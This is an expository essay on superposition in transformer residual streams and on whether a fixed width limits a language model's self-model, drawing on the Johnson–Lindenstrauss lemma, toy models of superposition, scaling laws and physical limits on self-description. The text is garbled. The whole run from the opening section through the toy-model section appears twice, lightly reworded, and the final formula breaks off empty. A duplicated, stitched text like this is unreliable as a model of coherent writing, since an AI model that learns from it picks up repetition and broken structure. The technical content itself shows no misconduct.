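# Superposition and Self-Representation in Fixed-Width Neural Networks

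## Superposition, sparsity and what a self-model would have to hold

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties than it has dimensions. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models use the idea to explain how a model can distinguish names, grammatical roles, programming languages and many other things using a vector of a few thousand numbers. If everything that one stage of a model's computation passes to the next has to fit into a vector of fixed length, there may not be room for an account of the model itself. Some people argue that there isn't, or not for a rich account. Others reply that superposition makes the vector's length nearly irrelevant, and still others that a useful account is short enough to fit anyway. The answer depends largely on geometry and on what one expects such an account to contain.

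### The residual stream and its features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called what passes through the stack a residual stream. At each token position, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer reads from the stream by a linear projection, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream only carries information between layers, so its number of dimensions, the width d, is something like memory or bandwidth. The width usually stays the same from the first layer to the last. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, lists widths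 of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

Researchers usually describe the contents of the stream in terms of features. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define a feature as a property of the input that most humans would recognise, such as "this text is in French", though they add that the field has no agreed definition. A discussion of self-models needs a slightly broader definition, one that also covers properties of the processing.

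Many researchers work with the hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in the stream. Call the direction of feature i wᵢ, a vector of length 1, and let fᵢ be the strength with which the feature is present, zero if it is absent. The stream vector h is then a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here n is the number of features for which the network has directions. The simplest way to recover feature i is a linear readout, one fixed weighted sum of the numbers in h. Taking the inner product with wᵢ gives

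wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The leading term is the wanted value. The rest is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. If all the directions were perpendicular to each other, every overlap wᵢ·wⱼ would be zero and the interference would vanish. But as Svozil (2025) notes in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, mutually perpendicular nonzero vectors are linearly independent, and a space of d dimensions contains at most d linearly independent vectors. A stream of width 4,096 therefore has room for at most 4,096 features with perpendicular directions.

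### Nearly perpendicular directions

The limit applies only if the directions must be exactly perpendicular. Suppose instead that a readout can tolerate a small overlap, so any two directions may have an inner product between −ε and ε. At ε = 0.1, this allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. That tolerance doesn't make room for any more directions in the plane, but it makes room for many more in high dimensions, where two random directions already tend to be almost perpendicular. Their overlap is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 1/64 at a width of 4,096.

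The standard result here is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. Take any n points in a space of however many dimensions. The lemma guarantees a map f into a space of only d dimensions that nearly preserves all the distances between them,

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²,

provided that d ≥ C·ln(n)/ε², where C is a constant. The original dimension does not appear in the condition, and n appears only inside a logarithm.

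To see what a statement about distances has to do with features, apply it to n perpendicular unit vectors in n dimensions, together with the origin. A linear map of this kind changes each squared length, and each squared distance between two of the vectors, by at most a factor of 1 ± ε. Lengths and distances together determine inner products, and the arithmetic leaves every inner product between −2ε and 2ε. The n perpendicular directions have become n nearly perpendicular ones in d dimensions. Turned round, the condition guarantees room for about

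n = exp(dε²/C)

such directions, a number that grows exponentially with the width.

*Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proved that for almost the whole useful range of ε, some sets of n points need a dimension of order log(n)/ε², even if the map is nonlinear. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) closed the remaining gap by showing that order log(2 + ε²n)/ε² dimensions are always enough for a linear map. For a fixed tolerance ε, the number of points that can be embedded still grows exponentially with the dimension.

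"Exponential" can mislead at the widths of real models, though. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) applies the formula to Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096, C = 8 and an overlap of 0.0645 estimated from the model's token vectors. The formula then guarantees only about eight directions, whereas exact perpendicularity already provides 4,096 and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With the same constant and a looser ε of 0.1, the formula gives 167 directions at width 4,096, about 28,000 at 8,192 and about 4.7 million at 12,288. The guaranteed number does grow exponentially, but it becomes large only at large widths, and Luisto warns that the lemma yields poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. The formula gives a lower bound, and an optimiser that spreads directions out can fit far more than the lemma guarantees. The formula also covers only pairs of directions, so it doesn't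 show what happens when many features are present together.

### Two features in one number

The smallest case of superposition needs only one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works it out in full. A single number h stores two features, each either absent (0) or present (1). One feature has the direction +1 and the other −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The overlap between the two directions is −1, the largest possible in magnitude.

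We can estimate the features from h with a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The estimate of f₁ is ReLU(h), and the estimate of f₂ is ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder recovers three of the four cases exactly. In the fourth, both features are present and cancel, so h is the same as when neither is present. No decoder can distinguish these two cases, because it receives the same number in both.

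How much the failure matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. Both are active with probability p², and only then is the estimate of f₁ wrong, by 1, so the mean squared error is p². The variance of a feature that takes the value 1 with probability p is p(1 − p). The usual score for such an estimate, R², is the share of the variance that the estimate accounts for, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average:

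R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.01 the score is 0.99, and one number can replace two for most purposes. The score drops to 0.57 at p = 0.3 and to zero at p = 0.5. The directions are the same at every p, but the features collide more often as p rises. This is why sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active on any one input, matters so much to the subject.

Sparsity does not help a linear readout in this example. Half of the variation in h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, so the squared correlation between h and f₁ is exactly 1/2 at every p, and no readout of the form ah + b scores higher. The ReLU readout scores higher whenever p is below 1/3. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score from a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's activations, does not show that the feature is missing.

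They also generalize the example into a definition. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to within a stated tolerance. The second requirement excludes overlapping features that can't be told apart. In the example, the two features meet the definition at p = 0.01 if the decoder includes a ReLU and the tolerance allows a shortfall in R² of 1% or a little more. With a linear decoder, they fail it at any tolerance under one half.

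### The toy models of 2022

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea of superposition its current form. Others had already suggested that networks might do something similar, and the mathematics of compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, was long established. The paper's contribution was to produce superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely.

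The input to such a network is a list x of n synthetic features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses x into d numbers, h = Wx. The transpose of W, a bias b and a ReLU then produce an approximate reconstruction, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on errors in important features.

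With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on S. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, four features shared the two dimensions as opposite pairs, like the +1 and −1 in the example above, and only the least important was missing. At 90%, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger run with twenty features and five dimensions, the less important features likewise moved into shared dimensions first as sparsity increased, and the most important ones last. A control network without the ReLU kept only the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

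Elhage and colleagues traced the difference to a balance between the benefit of representing one more feature and the interference it causes. As S approaches 1, almost every nonzero input has a single active feature. For these inputs, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so negative overlaps cause no error. A slightly negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the true signals. Without a ReLU, every overlap causes error, and the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs the interference.

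The pentagon was one of a family. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the group measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the vector for feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature alone in its dimension has D = 1, and a member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values did not spread evenly between 0 and 1. They clustered at 3/4 for features arranged as tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which are eight points in three dimensions. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the old puzzle of how mutually repelling charges settle on a sphere.

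The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Features that always appeared together tended to sit at right angles, which kept them from interfering with each other. When there wasn't enough room for that, they lay side by side, and in less sparse data they merged into one. Features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions.

These results may not fully carry over to a real language model. The 2022 group thought the geometry was probably partly a peculiarity of their set-up, and Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a different, quadratic objective forms one large shared block where the ReLU networks form small polygons. I would put a good deal of weight on the trade-off behind these shapes, but little on the shapes themselves.

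## Superposition, sparsity and what a self-model would have to hold

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties than it has dimensions. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models use the idea to explain how a model can distinguish names, grammatical roles, programming languages and much else using vectors of a few thousand numbers. If everything that one stage of a model's computation passes to the next has to fit into a vector of fixed length, is there room for an account of the model itself? Some people argue that there is not, or not for a rich account. Others reply that superposition makes the vector's length nearly irrelevant, and still others that a useful account is short enough to fit anyway. The answer depends largely on geometry and on what one expects such an account to contain.

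### The residual stream and its features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the vectors passing through the stack as a residual stream. At each token position, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds the result of its computation back in. The stream only carries information between layers, so its number of dimensions, the width d, acts something like memory or bandwidth. The width usually stays the same from the first layer to the last. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal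 vectors*, lists widths of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

Researchers usually describe the contents of the stream in terms of features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) treats a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is in French", though it notes that the field has no agreed definition. In a discussion of self-models, the word also has to cover properties of the processing.

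A common working hypothesis gives each feature its own direction in the stream. Call the direction of feature i wᵢ, a vector of length 1, and let fᵢ be the strength with which the feature is present, zero if it is absent. The stream vector h is then a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here n is the number of features for which the network has directions. The simplest way to recover feature i is a linear readout, one fixed weighted sum of the numbers in h. Taking the inner product with wᵢ gives

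wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The leading term is the wanted value. The rest is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. If every pair of directions were exactly perpendicular, all the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ would be zero and there would be no interference. But as Svozil (2025) notes in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, mutually perpendicular nonzero vectors are linearly independent, and a space of d dimensions contains at most d linearly independent vectors. A stream of width 4,096 can therefore hold at most 4,096 features with mutually perpendicular directions.

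### Nearly perpendicular directions

The limit holds only if the directions must be exactly perpendicular. Suppose a readout can tolerate a small overlap, so that any two directions may have an inner product between −ε and ε. At ε = 0.1, this allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. This tolerance adds no directions in the plane, but it allows many more in high dimensions because two random directions there are usually almost perpendicular already. Their overlap is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64 at a width of 4,096.

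The standard result here is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. Take any n points in a space of however many dimensions. The lemma guarantees a map f into a space of only d dimensions that nearly preserves all the distances between them,

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²,

provided that d ≥ C·ln(n)/ε², where C is a constant. The original dimension does not appear in the condition, and n appears only inside a logarithm.

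To see what a statement about distances has to do with features, apply it to n perpendicular unit vectors in n dimensions, together with the origin. A linear map of this kind changes each squared length, and each squared distance between two of the vectors, by at most a factor of 1 ± ε. Lengths and distances together determine inner products, and the arithmetic leaves every inner product between −2ε and 2ε. The n perpendicular directions have become n nearly perpendicular ones in d dimensions. Turned round, the condition guarantees room for about

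n = exp(dε²/C)

such directions, a number that grows exponentially with the width.

Mathematicians have since determined, up to a constant factor, how many dimensions the lemma requires. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for almost the whole useful range of ε, some sets of n points need order log(n)/ε² dimensions under any map, linear or not. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, closed the remaining gap by showing that order log(2 + ε²n)/ε² dimensions are always enough for a linear map. For a fixed ε, both results still allow the number of points to grow exponentially with the dimension.

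Although the formula grows exponentially with width, it can guarantee few directions at the widths of real models. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) applies it to Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096, C = 8 and an overlap of 0.0645 estimated from the model's token vectors. The result is about eight directions, whereas exact perpendicularity already provides 4,096 and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With the same constant and a looser ε of 0.1, the formula gives 167 directions at width 4,096, about 28,000 at 8,192 and about 4.7 million at 12,288. Luisto warns that the lemma tends to yield poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. The formula gives only a lower bound, and an optimiser that spreads directions apart can fit in far more. It also covers only pairs of directions, so it doesn't show what happens when many features are present together.

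### Two features in one number

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition in full. Two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), are stored in a single number h. One feature has the direction +1 and the other −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The overlap between the two directions is −1, which is as large in magnitude as an overlap can be.

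We can estimate the features from h with a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The estimate of f₁ is ReLU(h) and the estimate of f₂ is ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four cases come out exactly right. When both features are present, they cancel and h is the same as when neither is present, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart from h.

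How much the failure matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. Both are active with probability p², and only then is the estimate of f₁ wrong, by 1, so the mean squared error is p². The variance of a feature that takes the value 1 with probability p is p(1 − p). The usual score for such an estimate, R², is the share of the variance that the estimate accounts for, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average:

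R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.01 the score is 0.99, and one number can replace two for most purposes. The score drops to 0.57 at p = 0.3 and to zero at p = 0.5. The directions are the same at every p, but the features are active together more often as p rises. This is why sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active on any one input, matters so much to the subject.

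Sparsity does not help a linear readout in this example. Half of the variation in h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, so the squared correlation between h and f₁ is exactly 1/2 at every p, and no readout of the form ah + b scores higher. The ReLU readout does better whenever p is below 1/3. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score from a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's activations to search for a feature, does not show that the feature is missing.

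They also define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 2% on R², the two features in the example meet this definition at p = 0.01 if the decoder includes a ReLU, but not if it is linear.

### The toy models of 2022

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its current form. Others had already suggested that networks might do something similar, and mathematicians had long studied compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements. The paper's contribution was to demonstrate superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely.

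The input to such a network is a list x of n invented features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses x into d numbers, h = Wx. The network then uses the transpose of W, a bias b and a ReLU to compute an approximation of x, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on errors in important features.

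How the network represented five features in two dimensions depended on S. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, four features shared the two dimensions as opposite pairs, as in the +1 and −1 example above, and only the least important feature was left out. At 90%, the network represented all five in a pentagon. In a larger run with twenty features and five dimensions, the less important features also began sharing dimensions first as sparsity increased, and the most important ones last. A control network without the ReLU represented only the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

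Elhage and colleagues traced the difference to a balance between the benefit of representing one more feature and the resulting interference. As S approaches 1, almost every nonzero input has only one active feature. A negative overlap then adds no error, because the ReLU sets the spurious negative signal to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes the interference from small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the true signals. Without a ReLU, every overlap adds error, and the benefit of an extra feature never exceeds the interference.

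The pentagon was one of a family. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the group measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the vector for feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature alone in its dimension has D = 1, and a member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values did not spread evenly between 0 and 1. They clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which are eight points in three dimensions. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the old puzzle of how mutually repelling charges settle on a sphere.

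The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Features that always appeared together tended to be at right angles, so they did not interfere with each other, while features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions. When there were too few dimensions to keep co-occurring features at right angles, they pointed in similar directions instead, and in less sparse data they merged into one.

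The group thought the geometry was probably in part a peculiarity of their set-up, and Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a different, quadratic objective forms one large shared block in cases where the ReLU networks form small polygons. The shapes therefore deserve little weight, and much less than the trade-off behind them. Within a year, Gurnee and colleagues had searched seven real language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. In the early layers, they found many neurons that respond to unrelated word sequences, and features, such as the compound "social security", that only a combination of these neurons picks out. The middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. The study makes superposition in language models credible, but it examined neurons inside the layers. Individual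 coordinates have no special meaning in the residual stream, the channel that matters for self-models, so the study does not measure superposition there.

### Features available and features active

The number of features for which a network has directions, n, is easy to confuse with k, the number active at one token position and one layer. The difference is like that between the size of a dictionary and the length of a sentence. If a million features are each active one time in ten thousand, n is a million and k is about a hundred.

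The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns n, the total number of features, while interference depends on k, the number active at once. Inactive features have fⱼ = 0, so they add nothing to the sum for wᵢ·h, however many there are. For k active features of similar strength with unrelated directions, Svozil puts the typical interference at about √(k/d), which does not depend on n. How large k can grow before a readout fails is harder to determine and depends on the decoder.

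When three features are stored as directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, the accuracy of the readout depends on how many are active at once, even though the number available is always three. Here n is 3, d is 2, and any two directions have an overlap of −1/2. With one feature active at strength 1, the inner products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU recovers the correct values exactly. With two features active at full strength, each reads as 1/2 instead of 1. With all three active at full strength, the vectors add up to zero, so the stream is the same as if no features were active.

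A model could therefore have room for a million features about itself, which depends on n, and still never be able to represent them all at once, which depends on k.

### What "self-representation" can mean

A self-model is information a network holds about its own states, dispositions or workings, in a form it can use. People who ask whether a transformer has room for one do not always mean the same thing.

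The term "self-model" may refer to facts about the system that stay the same from one token to the next, such as that it is a language model with a certain name, that it translates well and counts letters badly, and that its answers to medical questions tend to be cautious. The weights can store these facts, which need to enter the residual stream only where they are relevant to the text.

Or they may mean a running account of some current internal states. For example, it might show that a concept is active although nobody has mentioned it, or that two candidate answers are nearly tied. The weights cannot hold this account in advance, because it changes with the text. Some layer has to compute it and add it to the stream, alongside everything else that later layers need. The width it needs depends on how many states it covers and on whether the features involved are active rarely or most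 of the time.

In its most demanding sense, a self-model would be a complete record of all internal states, which is more than the residual stream can hold at 16-bit precision. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that a single MLP layer, the part of a transformer block that contains its neurons, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons already passed outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. At a width of 4,096, the stream would have to record 409,600 values in 4,096 numbers. Precision matters because, as Shi and colleagues point out, even one number could encode any amount of information if its precision were unlimited. At 16 bits per number, the stream carries at most 65,536 bits at each token position, while the neuron values take up about 6.5 million.

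The tokens and the weights together determine the value of every neuron, so one could object that the text is already, in a thin sense, a complete record. But the network would have to run again to extract anything from that record, so it can hardly use it in that form. A compressed record that kept only the important values would fit better, and would be a running account. The dispute about width is therefore about standing facts and running accounts.

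## The case that width still limits self-representation

A running account of a model's internal states has to fit into the residual stream beside everything else the model needs at that moment. The bandwidth argument holds that there isn't enough room for both, at least if the account is to be a rich one. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. A self-model that later layers can use has to share the d dimensions of the residual stream with the information the model needs for its task.
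2. Superposition increases the number of available features, n, but not the number of bits that d numbers can hold.
3. Every feature that is active adds interference to the readout of the others.
4. Information about the model's own state matters at every token, so the features that carry it are active all or most of the time.
5. The network has to compute the self-model as well as carry it, and this takes further width.

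If all five are true, a transformer of fixed width can have a richer self-model only by becoming worse at its task. Superposition would help little, because it saves room only for features that are rarely active.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Its premises come from separate work on coding theory, small trained networks, scaling and physics, most of which does not mention self-models. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) comes closest. It argues that current models lack the faithful self-model a system would need to keep improving itself without outside help, but it gives three reasons that don't involve width. First, there is no good evidence that a deployed model has access to its own weights, which are orders of magnitude too large for its context window, the text it can take in at once. Second, a single pass through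 the layers has limited depth, whereas a full self-simulation would have to include the simulation itself, and so on without end. Third, errors in an approximate self-description compound when the system applies it repeatedly. A wider stream would solve none of these problems, and it would make the first worse because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width.

### Which premises are theorems

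Premise 1 follows from the architecture, but only for one token position and one pass through the layers. Attention heads can read from the streams at earlier positions, so a model could spread a slowly changing self-representation over many vectors. But only the current position's vector can carry information about what the layers have just done there.

Premise 2 is a theorem that is easy to prove, because the precision of the d numbers limits how many bits they can carry, whatever the feature directions are.

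Premise 3 is partly a theorem. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a bound that Lloyd Welch proved in 1974. For any n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n at least d, the largest overlap satisfies

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

For 32,000 directions at width 4,096, the right-hand side is about 0.0146, only slightly below the 1/64 that is typical of random directions. The premise also includes the stronger claim that interference grows with every active feature, but this is true only on average, for a linear readout when the directions are unrelated. A nonlinear readout can remove some of the interference, and a network can keep a few features in dimensions that nothing else uses.

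Premise 4 is empirical, and the argument depends on it most. In the toy models of 2022, dense features got a dimension each or no representation at all. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a similar pattern in small transformers that perform a fixed procedure, such as reversing or sorting a list. The reversal transformer, which a compiler had produced from a hand-written program, started with a 45-dimensional residual stream but needed only about 12 features, and the sorting transformer needed about 10. When the residual streams were projected into fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed. Superposition relies on rarely active features, and such tasks have few of them.

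A self-model made of permanently active features would presumably need about one dimension per feature too. A hundred such features would take up 2.4% of a stream of width 4,096, and ten thousand would not fit. So even if premise 4 is true, the argument's strength depends on how many of these features a self-model needs.

As for premise 5, something has to compute a self-model. Shi and colleagues review proofs that computing can need far more width than storing. But these proofs concern particular families of logical tasks, and extending them to self-models is a conjecture.

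### A crowded channel

The best-known observation in favour of premise 1 comes from Elhage and colleagues, who calculated in 2021 that the neurons before the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. The layers after the midpoint contain the same number of neurons, and everything they receive from the earlier layers has to pass through the stream. The group concluded that the stream's bandwidth should be in very high demand.

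Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that models free up space in the residual stream. Information stays in the stream until some layer removes it, and a few neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they read. Some attention heads seemed to do the same, attending mostly to the current token and writing back a negative copy of what they read. Clearing information this way would be less useful in a network with spare room. But Elhage and colleagues noted that these components might delete information only in certain situations, for reasons unrelated to space.

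The ratio of 100 to 1 can overstate the competition for space in the stream, because it includes neurons that are silent on the current token and so add nothing. The same work found that in wide models the token vectors used to read the input and produce the output are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other layers. The ratio makes competition for space plausible, but it doesn't show that a self-model would be left without enough.

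Some evidence suggests that models can report on only a small part of their activity. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An and Xiong (2025) showed models a series of sentences, each labeled according to how strongly it had activated a chosen direction inside the model. The models learned from these examples to report and control their activations along some directions. The reportable directions formed a space with far fewer dimensions than the activations.

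One would expect this if the task left little capacity for a self-model, but also if training had done little to reward self-monitoring. A better test of the width explanation would compare models that differ in width and as little else as possible, and check whether the reportable space grows with width.

### Why a complete self-model is impossible

The most general result comes from physics. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) proved that no physical system can work out a complete description of itself by observing itself, and that adding a component for self-monitoring does not help.

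The paper assumes a finite system that interacts with its environment weakly enough that the two are not entangled, so each has a definite internal state. Everything that passes between them then has to cross a boundary that carries far fewer bits than either side contains. The system contains physical mechanisms, which the paper calls quantum reference frames, that turn bits on the boundary into meaningful measurements, much as a metre stick turns two marks into a length.

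The proof compares the number of bits such a mechanism can read with the number needed to specify it. In a simple case, a mechanism that reads m bits takes on the order of m² log₂ m bits to specify, which is about 330 for m = 10, ignoring constant factors. To determine its own size or the function it computes, the mechanism would have to examine all 330 degrees of freedom, but it can read only ten bits. A second component could not determine these from outside either, because it can read the first only across a boundary, just as it reads the environment. Adding a third component to monitor the second would not help, because the third would have the same restriction.

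Fields and colleagues apply this to artificial neural networks. A unit's activation is available only to the units downstream of it, and a connection's weight is available only to that connection, so no part of the network has access to the whole architecture or to the function the network computes.

The theorem rules out only a complete self-model, and the bandwidth argument needs a much stronger conclusion. It applies equally to networks of width 100 and width 100,000, so it doesn't show how much self-representation a given width allows. A self-model that predicted 99% of a system's behaviour would still be incomplete. Fields and colleagues state explicitly that systems can have models of themselves, though they think these models can only be heuristic and that a system can learn them only under supervision from its environment. The need for supervision hardly restricts a language model,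 since training is supervision of this kind.

They also conclude that a system cannot test its self-model against its own observations. That conclusion seems too strong for partial self-models. A language model can predict how it will answer a question, answer it, and compare the answer with its prediction.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. A self-model has a finite number of stable internal states, each of which covers many microscopic states, so it cannot distinguish between microscopic states covered by the same stable state. The same holds in a transformer for any two patterns of neuron activity that leave identical vectors in the stream. The lost differences may or may not be important.

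A finite system cannot in general obtain a full description of itself by self-inspection. But someone outside can supply one as a program, and the system can then contain it and use it to simulate itself. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* takes up this distinction, which goes back to John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines.

### Superposition as an obstacle in itself

In a more pessimistic version of the argument, superposition is part of the problem. On this view, so many concepts share the same neurons in the upper layers of a capable model that the model cannot cleanly separate one of its own functions from the rest. Any self-model it forms would therefore be slightly wrong, and the errors would compound when it used that self-model to model itself again. If each round kept 90% of the previous round's accuracy, ten rounds would leave about 35%. More capable models would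 then know themselves less well, unless they could write their state into their context, where representations don't overlap. The argument is informal, and no experiment accompanies it.

One weak point in the case for a width limit is that neurons responding to many concepts are not a reliable sign of interference. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network's feature directions can be perfectly perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features, even though the features do not interfere with each other.

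The argument also seems to confuse how hard entangled representations are for researchers to take apart with how hard they are for later layers to use. Researchers have difficulty because they don't know the directions in advance. But training adjusted a later layer's weights together with those of the layers that wrote into the stream, so that layer may easily read a feature that an outside observer would struggle to find.

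Compounding errors are a more serious worry, but they arise only when a system models itself repeatedly and nothing corrects the errors in between. A model that reads its own uncertainty once, to decide whether to hedge an answer, incurs the interference once. Deep recursion would incur it repeatedly. Writing things down is a possible remedy, but Zhang and colleagues object that a model reasoning in text iterates over its own words, not the workings that produced them.

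### What models pay for limited width

If interference harms performance, narrow models should do worse than wide ones, and the difference should shrink predictably as width increases. Liu and colleagues set out to explain this pattern. They used a network like the toy models of 2022 and varied how quickly feature frequencies fall from the most common feature to the rarest, and how much superposition the network uses. They controlled superposition with a training term that either shrinks the feature vectors or pushes them towards length 1.

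With little superposition, the network represented the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss, the average squared error, came almost entirely from the dropped features, so how fast the loss fell as width increased depended on how common those features were.

With strong superposition, the network represented nearly all features, and the loss came from their overlaps. The average squared overlap between well-spread directions is about 1/d, and the loss fell at about the same rate, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. This held for a wide range of frequency distributions. The loss fell faster only when frequencies dropped off steeply, with the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/iᵅ and α above about 1.5.

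At a given width and degree of superposition, the loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of features active at once. Together, the two findings give an interference loss of about k/d, up to a constant, where k is the average number of active features and d is the width. Going from five active features to six would raise the loss by a fifth, and making the network a fifth wider would bring it back down. In the toy model, then, the features of a self-model would add to the loss just as any other features would, with no threshold at which the loss suddenly jumps. The tests covered only a handful of active features out of a thousand, so extending the proportionality to the much larger numbers in a language model is a guess.

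Liu and colleagues then studied four families of real models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature whose direction is its vector in the output matrix, which converts the final stream vector into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the prediction loss that depends on model size also fell roughly as 1/d, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a model family DeepMind trained to study scaling, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

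These numbers are close to the prediction, but they don't establish the mechanism. Shi and colleagues object that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The toy network also has no transformer layers, whereas a self-model would have to operate in the middle layers, where the features are not tokens and nobody has a full list of them.

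Depth is another complication. In the families that Liu and colleagues examined, wider models are usually deeper as well, so an exponent fitted to width may partly reflect depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two with the formula

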